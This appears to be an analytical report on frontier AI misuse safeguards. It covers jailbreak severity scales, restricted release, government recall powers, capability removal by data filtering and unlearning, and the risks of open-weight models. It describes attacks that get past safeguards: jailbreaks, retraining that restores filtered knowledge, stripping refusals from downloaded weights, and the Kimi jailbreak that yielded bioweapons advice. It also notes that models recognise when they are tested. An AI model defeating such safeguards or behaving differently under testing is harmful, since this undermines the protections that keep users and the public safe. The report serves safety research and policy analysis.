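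If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, however broad, easy and well known it is. Anthropic's example uses Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would rate as serious. One that led a model to do the same thing today would score zero, because other available tools have improved.

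According to Anthropic, Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models. The scale would therefore rate the jailbreak as merely informational, even though it had just led to the company's best model being taken offline for 18 days. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and its partners include other developers whose models the scale would grade.

The axes look reasonable. CNAS, which sells no models, proposed a similar set a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. The CNAS axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the extracted material is, with a low rating for anything already available. "Depth" distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that holds up through a long autonomous attack. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although the difference mattered a great deal in the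 UK institute's tests of Fable 5. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported attack and try it on models from across the industry, so that developers would not be rating jailbreaks of their own models.

Using today's tools as the baseline is harder to defend for every purpose. It is sensible for deciding which weakness to fix immediately, but not for deciding whether companies should have released their models. If several companies release equally dangerous models with the same weakness, a jailbreak of any one of them could score zero. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report avoided this problem by using a fixed 2023 baseline.

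### Full capability for vetted users

Developers have a third option besides a model that refuses and a model that lacks the ability. They can restrict release, giving vetted users the full capability and everyone else a guarded version or no access.

Anthropic has tried both forms of restricted release. In April 2026 it gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 12 partners and then to about 40 more American software companies, and offered the public no model of that class. For everyone else, this worked much like a limit on capability, because users can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. In June, Anthropic offered the public the same underlying model as its partners, but behind classifiers, so only the strength of those classifiers kept ordinary users from Mythos. Only the April version therefore answers someone who thinks safeguards are worthless.

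The June arrangement still lets the developer make safeguards stricter than it could if it relied on them alone, because vetted users have a second version. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, make requests that look just like a criminal's. Anthropic blocks such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate, but at least some defenders can do the work on the second version. OpenAI has a similar system for its models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. Anthropic kept its two versions after the recall and still had them in September with Fable 5.1.

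Vetting fails in its own ways. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model, Tom's Hardware reports. Later, officials objected that Anthropic had given access to a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when asked. The risk also grows with the list. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting the wrong person in, the chance of at least one leak would be

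1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

with 12 partners and 78% with 150. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations at the time of the order. The 1% is invented, but any fixed figure gives the same pattern. A leak of this kind is less damaging than a public jailbreak, because the company can close one account without affecting anyone else.

Limiting access to a short list of users also has drawbacks. The June order shut out the UK AI Security Institute, as Zvi noted, and so excluded some of the people best able to find weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Moussouris argues for giving defenders the widest possible access, since flaws remain in software whether or not a model is allowed to find them. She also expected rival and open-weight models to match Mythos within months. If she is right, restricted release mainly gives the vetted users extra time, and its value depends on how many flaws they fix before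 everyone has the same tools.

### The power to block a model

The Commerce Department used export law to stop Fable 5, but that law was poorly suited to the stated danger, which was that a hostile user could jailbreak the model. The order restricted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal with a working jailbreak could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access.

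Lawyers disagree about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review's blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts more doubt on it. Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. Fable 5's users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised similar objections, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

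The formal process for new models was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. After the recall, few companies could treat this as entirely optional. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow that path. He expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Under this approach, the government could restrict any model it considers dangerous enough without stating its criteria beforehand.

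Others want Congress to set the conditions. Senator Mark Warner called for a law on testing and approving frontier models, with consistent standards. Amodei had gone further shortly before the clash. He wanted mandatory testing and audits, and a government power to block or reverse a deployment when outside assessors find unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). A jailbreak would then be evidence about the risk, but not enough by itself to justify a recall. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety. Audits would supply the evidence that the June order lacked, but somebody would still need the authority to act on it.

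CNAS proposes matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. The mildest response is to patch the weakness. For more severe jailbreaks, the government could call for broader changes to the safeguards, then for limiting access to users with verified identities, and finally for ending public access. Under this approach, Amazon's finding would probably have led to a patch, which is also how the affair ended.

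The timing of checks is also a problem. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that pre-release checks face heavy commercial pressure to finish quickly. She would rather have assessors examine each company's most capable models every few months, released or not. Jailbreaks strengthen her point, because they can be found after release. Amazon's researchers reported theirs two days after Fable 5 launched, and the UK institute was still testing the model when it was released. A government that could block models only before release could not have acted on either finding.

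## Experiments in removing dangerous capability from models

If no safeguard is good enough, the model itself must lack the dangerous ability, which is step 5 of the argument. Weak models already lack it. The developer of a strong model would have to prevent the ability from forming or remove it, then show that the model still lacks it after attempts to restore it.

Researchers have mostly tested removing dangerous capabilities on small models, and have had real success with factual knowledge in biology and medicine. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking ability in one of its largest models, but removed much less of it.

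### Filtering documents, filtering words and unlearning

In document filtering, the developer runs a classifier over the training text, discards the documents it marks as dangerous, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Users can't jailbreak this classifier because it runs only before training.

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, since an article about growing vegetables without soil may mention food poisoning in only one sentence. Token filtering targets only the words about the forbidden subject. Loss masking, a milder variant, lets the model read those words but does not train it to predict them. Removal, a stricter variant, also hides the words from the model by replacing them with a blank marker.

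Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it takes much less compute than training a new one. In one common method, the developer trains the model further on a set of harmless text and a set of dangerous text. This training preserves the model's internal activity on the harmless text but pushes its activity on the dangerous text towards a random pattern, so the model can no longer use the dangerous information.

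Unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the model's parameters. It tends to make only a small change to abilities that took an enormous amount of training to form, and a little more training can undo that change. Refusal training has the same weakness. So even a model that fails every question after unlearning may be a poor basis for an inability argument, because a red team could train the ability back in.

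### A model that never read the papers

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of document filtering. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter had two stages. An AI model compiled a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Documents with hardly any of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to discard. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the list, 8.4% of those in the main phase of training.

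The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the team saw no loss from filtering.

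The team then simulated an attacker who has the weights by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Protections added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these protections, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same retraining had no such effect on the filtered models.

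The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power would not stop an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more, but they think good training material may be the main obstacle, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000, so the protection might stop that person but not a richer group. Only one attacker has to pay, because others can copy a retrained model as easily as a jailbreak.

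O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the filtered models' training text, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone did. It made them barely harder to retrain and often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On questions with four choices, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the accuracy above guessing:

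(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, the unfiltered one knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. So there was little knowledge to remove, and the filter left most of it in place. The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose. More aggressive filters mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

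The classifier that was best at recognising dangerous text in a preliminary test did not help when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, and the resulting model got slightly better at the dangerous questions. They suggest that the AI-written test documents did not resemble real training data. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether a filter works, which would be very expensive for the largest models.

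### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have enough weapons knowledge for filtering to show an effect. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a model trained on document-filtered data with about a thirtieth of the training computation, and as well as one trained with token removal with about a seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions, did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and kept their scores in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

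The factor of 7,000 describes only how little the model learned. To test how hard it is to teach the model afterwards, Rathi and Radford retrained their filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Protection | Retraining text needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
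| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

Document filtering looks much weaker in Rathi and Radford's experiments than in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, where it beat protections added after training by more than a factor of ten. But Rathi and Radford measured how much text a model needed to recover fully, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how far scores had recovered after a fixed amount of retraining. O'Brien's team also chose to discard too many documents rather than too few. A developer who cites either result in a safety case should therefore say what counts as recovery.

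As models grew, retraining also took a smaller share of the original training effort, regardless of how they were protected. So although larger filtered models start out further behind their unfiltered counterparts, they take proportionally less training to restore.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering interferes with refusal training. After the same refusal training, the models with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. This is probably because a model can easily distinguish text it has learned about from text it hasn't. The models with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So a developer can use both refusal training and capability limits, and a good filter may make refusals more reliable.

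### Removable modules

Filtering training data withholds dangerous knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to keep the knowledge but confine it to parts of the model the developer can switch off. They add a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, the virology modules learned from every batch of virology text, while the shared network learned from only about half of the batches. Deleting the virology modules then removed about as much virology knowledge as filtering would have. With four subjects, each of which can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 possible versions, so a developer could keep virology for a vetted laboratory and delete it for the public.

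Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modules matched filtering at every size, and the gap between a model with a module and the same model without it widened with size. But their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a longer attack to recover some of the knowledge. They also measured how well the models predict text but not how well the models carry out tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

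All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The trends with size are encouraging, but nobody has published a test of filtering from the start of training near that scale.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering training data limits what a model remembers, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

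At the time, the team thought this might not matter much, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. The uplift trials lent that view some support, because AI gave novices no clear advantage in the virology exercise where everyone received the key paper.

O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. He worries that his paper was too optimistic about filtering and relied too much on how people used chatbots in summer 2025. He points out that he gains enormously from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, even though he already knows how to program. By the same reasoning, an agent that can find, read and apply papers could help an attacker a great deal even if it knew few of the relevant facts at the start.

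This is a serious problem for step 5. A developer could keep dangerous papers out of a filtered model's search results, or train the model not to work with them, but those measures are safeguards that a jailbreak might defeat. The inability argument then depends partly on the protections it was supposed to replace. One could also object that if those protections are good enough to keep dangerous facts out of the conversation, the developer didn't need the filter.

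Supporters of filtering can answer that the layers fail for different reasons. During the eleven months when Anthropic's blocking classifiers were not running on its contractor platforms, a filtered model would still have lacked the dangerous knowledge. A novice using a filtered model would also have to work out which papers to supply, and the novices in the laboratory trial had trouble even knowing which materials to request.

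### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before making the weights public. The company gives its account in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Maier (2026) examines the post's security section in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and post-training, and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything.

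The models had three attempts at each task, which was to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in real software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

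So the score would have risen by 57.5 points with the security data and rose by 48 without it. Removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The share of tasks that the model failed did double, from 9.5% to 19%, which sounds more impressive. But suppose that all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt was independent. The chance of success on a single attempt would then be

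1 − 0.095^(1/3) ≈ 54%

with the security data and

1 − 0.19^(1/3) ≈ 43%

without it. An attacker would need about 2.4 attempts on average instead of 1.8, which is a small obstacle for someone who can let the model retry all night.

Safeguards have achieved more than this against hacking, at least while the developer controls access. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, did far worse against Fable 5 than against the less protected Opus 4.8. That test and Moonshot's are too different to compare exactly, but they don't support the idea that limiting capability works better against hacking. Moonshot could not have relied on classifiers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

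Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It doesn't claim to have made the model harmless. Maier welcomes the comparison with and without the data as something developers rarely publish, but notes that the test is Moonshot's own and that outsiders can't check how the closed models did on it. O'Brien considers the results weak and says one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing". He also complains that headlines such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) leave out this nuance.

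### Why the hacking ability survived

Moonshot's method may have been too limited. K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, and Moonshot describes removing data only from the later stages of training. Whatever the base model had learned about security remained, and better post-training may have taught K3.1 Pro to use it. A model trained on filtered data from the beginning, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, might have scored much lower. Moonshot may also have missed some of the relevant data.

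The more troubling explanation is that models learn to hack by learning ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake, work out what the computer will do as a result, and keep testing programs until one works. A good programmer does all of this when fixing bugs, so a developer who removes tasks labelled as security from training still teaches the model most of the skill.

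*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an outside test of K3 as it stood in July, gives some apparent evidence against this. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) relays that K3 was far behind the leading models in hacking, although it came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. A model can therefore be strong in general and still weak at hacking, at least for a while. But K3 was also far behind in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability. Three months later, its successor was solving most of Moonshot's exploit tasks without the security data, so whatever had limited K3's hacking was temporary.

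### Facts and skills

The crossword assistant shows why some abilities are easier to remove than others. If the newspaper removes every text that contains the surname of a village's first mayor, the assistant can't answer a clue that asks for it. But an assistant that is good at spelling would still solve an anagram, even if the newspaper removed every crossword ever printed.

Much of the biology in these experiments is specific factual knowledge, like the mayor's name. O'Brien and colleagues argue that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can find its source. They say that tendencies such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out abusive text had sometimes made models easier to attack. Developers still need refusal training or something like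 it for these tendencies.

Biology and cybersecurity do not differ sharply in how easily dangerous capability can be separated from legitimate knowledge. An attacker working on a biological weapon would also need help with failed experiments, which multiple-choice tests hardly measure. That help draws on general laboratory knowledge of the sort that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can separate from legitimate biology. Roland and colleagues did isolate cybersecurity, but they tested how well a model predicts research papers on the subject, which is closer to testing knowledge of hacking than the ability to do it. O'Brien thinks it is plausibly difficult to remove offensive hacking ability without harming other software engineering, though he says he once thought the same about biology. Anthropic accepts that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate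 them cleanly.

A developer could therefore have a reasonable inability argument for some biological threats and none for hacking, even for the same model.

### What scientists and defenders lose

Filtering mostly hurts people who work close to the filtered subject. The slight drop in biology that Rathi and Radford found and Chen and colleagues' experience with aggressive filters fit this pattern. In security, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The same data that teaches a model to exploit a flaw may teach it to recognise one, so removing it could leave those teams with a worse tool. Moonshot's comparison covers only exploits, so it doesn't show whether the model also became worse at defence.

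Supporters of filtering reply that few users need the dangerous material, and that developers can supply it to them separately. A filtered model can still use dangerous text it is given, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting it to a restricted library only when it is working for a trusted user. Modules could restrict access in the same way inside the model. A developer could also train a second version on the filtered-out text and offer it to vetted laboratories. All three options require the kind of identity checks and account controls that Anthropic uses for Mythos 5, so the safety case again rests partly on safeguards. They are still safer than relying on refusals alone, because a jailbreak of the public version would not give access to the missing knowledge.

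### What a capable model can work out

A reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a model trained on chemistry and physics might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general principles, especially if the user describes the desired result without naming the weapon. To prevent that, the reader argued, a developer would have to remove the underlying science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either change would ruin the model for ordinary use.

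How far this applies depends on the kind of knowledge. Many facts in biology come from experiments, and reasoning alone can't establish how a particular organism will behave. A model that reconstructs a procedure will also make mistakes, which a novice may not notice. However, the reader who raised the objection conceded that language models had been poor at this sort of invention, and they have become much better at original reasoning since then. None of the filtering experiments tested reconstruction by a model that is good at research, because the models were far too small.

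O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest now in methods that stop a model from learning or reasoning about dangerous material, even when an attacker supplies it. He thinks this will take new science, not just larger versions of existing methods.

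## Open-weight models: tests and release decisions

O'Brien addresses his warning to developers of open-weight models because they have little else to rely on. The five-step argument holds for a hosted model only if attackers can get past every safeguard. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can run the model without most of those safeguards.

### What stops working after a download

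Suppose the newspaper lets subscribers download its crossword assistant and run it at home. The newspaper can no longer see their questions, so it won't notice someone working through the whole grid. Closing a subscriber's account won't disable the copy on their computer. The classifier was a separate program on the newspaper's own machines, and a cheating subscriber has no reason to install it. If the assistant turns out to be too good, the newspaper can delete the file from its website but can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

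The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the same losses for real models and stresses that they are permanent. Refusal training is part of the model, so downloaded copies still have it, but anyone with the weights can usually remove it with a little retraining.

Attackers may meet few refusals from open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers easily got past these refusals. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US testing body CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run such a model themselves can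 get around its safeguards, however robust.

The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for all users at once. Within three weeks, Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, and the new classifier applied to every user of Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

A few practical obstacles remain. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers. Running the largest models privately takes a lot of hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a novice would have to rent servers. The hardware obstacle is temporary, though. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home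 graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year or less.

Step 4 of the argument is therefore nearly true for open models, where refusal training stops only people who won't alter the model or switch to another. Because open models have so few other safeguards, the developer has to show either that the model can't give dangerous help or that it adds little to what attackers already have. OpenAI tried to show both before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

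### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that refusal rates describe the model as released, which a determined attacker can change. Their team at OpenAI therefore trained one copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a model of that quality from scratch.

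One set of biology questions shows why refusal rates mislead. Human experts score about 20% on the questions, which cover the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, but the altered copy scored higher than the experts. The altered copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill.

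A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this level. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse. On four internal sets of biology questions, gpt-oss scored one point higher on one and lower on the other three. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. So if o3 was below "High", gpt-oss probably was too, even after an expensive attempt to make it dangerous. This is an inability argument, and it depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3.

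The team also compared gpt-oss with three existing open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered copy was generally the most capable in biology, scoring three to five points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. But the team had not retrained the other models, which probably inflated its lead. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do.

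The extra training did almost nothing to improve the model's hacking. The altered copy did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of OpenAI's simulated networks. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with security. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

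OpenAI had also limited what gpt-oss learned about biology by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology collections. The halving made no visible difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had trained on the full amount, got similar biology scores after its refusals were removed in the same way. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a much larger effect.

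The study is more informative than a refusal rate, but it may still understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Their results also reflect OpenAI's best methods in August 2025, and people will still have the gpt-oss weights when methods have improved. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that a comparison made on the day of release cannot settle how much harm a model will do later. It also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes any test before release less reliable.

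### The Kimi K3 family

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, reported that K3's hacking ability was well behind that of the leading closed models but ahead of that of every earlier open model. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks on flaws in browser software, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20.

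K3 did better at a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it got through 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If one in ten is its true success rate, an attacker who could make ten attempts would have a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of at least one success. Real networks are harder, because they have defenders and alarms and this one had neither. Still, less than a year earlier gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network it tried without hints.

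K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The tests covered only hacking, so they gave the public no information about biology before the weights were due for release.

On 29 September the BBC reported that Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, had jailbroken two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), the news site bdnews24's summary of the report, Mindgard's founder said a jailbroken Kimi also made unprompted harmful suggestions on other topics. Mindgard believed hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computers and launch attacks from there.

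Mindgard had emailed Moonshot about this on 27 July, the last day of the planned window for publishing K3's weights, and wrote again a week later. Mindgard says it heard nothing until the BBC approached Moonshot for comment in September. Moonshot then began an internal review, said it welcomed outside scrutiny, and told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

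Wallace and colleagues consider evidence such as a high refusal rate inadequate for an open model. The slow reply matters too, but mainly for Moonshot's own service, where the company could still have blocked the technique and closed the route to its computers. Even an immediate fix would have come too late for copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

The jailbreak is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than the headlines suggest. The advice it produced may not have made anyone more capable of causing harm. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so a jailbreak adds little to what they can already do. It mainly helps people who use the model through someone else's service.

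Moonshot took more precautions with K3.1 Pro. It tried to remove some of the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights on 4 November. It again offered the model on its own service first, this time 12 days before releasing the weights.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release often argue that the right question is how much a release adds to the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk and propose a way of assessing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps:

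1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of what publishing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework requires specific claims. Saying that an open model can write phishing emails covers only the first step, because criminals wrote such emails before open models existed and email scanners already catch many of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier writers often disagreed because they had studied different steps and made different assumptions. They also judged that research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse.

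OpenAI's study provides evidence for the fourth step but little on the third or fifth. Wallace and colleagues say they treated test scores as the only factor in how much a model adds to the risk.

The team compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, because an attacker might get similar help from the real o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into harmless ones. If o3's safeguards do keep some attackers out, those attackers would gain more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests.

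The five-step argument therefore implies that if the safeguards on a hosted model achieve nothing, publishing an equally capable model adds very little risk, which some of its supporters may not like. Anyone who thinks publishing Fable 5's weights would have been much more dangerous than hosting the model must believe its safeguards stop or delay somebody. A partial exception is that an attacker with the weights can teach the model new abilities, which no jailbreak can do. But for gpt-oss in biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and improving its use of a web browser.

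### How small steps add up

A test of marginal risk can also approve a series of releases that nobody would have approved as a single step. Suppose that developers publish a model whenever it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 20% over the best open model available. Ten releases in a row could all pass, and together they would multiply the chance by

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.

Every developer in the series could truthfully say that its own release added little risk, even if the total increase were large. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend that developers of open models consider absolute risk as well. Measuring against a fixed baseline, like the 2023 one Anthropic chose for its safeguards report, would also show the accumulated increase.

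Rules that compare open models with closed ones have a similar flaw. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier. Moonshot makes the same comparison when it defends K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it trails closed models. Both standards rise whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model, so open models can become far more dangerous over the years without exceeding them.

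However, an absolute limit protects people only if most of the capable developers observe it. If a company holds back a model that is no better than one anybody can download, it loses users and prevents little harm. The marginal test is therefore persuasive for each release taken alone, and a limit on the whole series of releases would probably require an agreement or a law.

### How far behind open models are

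The gap between open and closed models determines how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep an ability out of general circulation. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) counts the days back from the release of a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index. Epoch AI uses its own index. For hacking, AISI has run tests, and Alexander Barry estimates the gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

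| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days when the weights came out, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

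The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so measuring it on a launch date gives the smallest figure. The measured lag also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another general index at its launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may explain part of the difference.

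The gap in hacking ability had narrowed by the middle of 2026. AISI had measured it at six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that the newer result might not hold after the unusually large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Barry's slightly longer estimate from October is consistent with that. By his estimate, open models would match Fable 5's hacking ability around the turn of the year.

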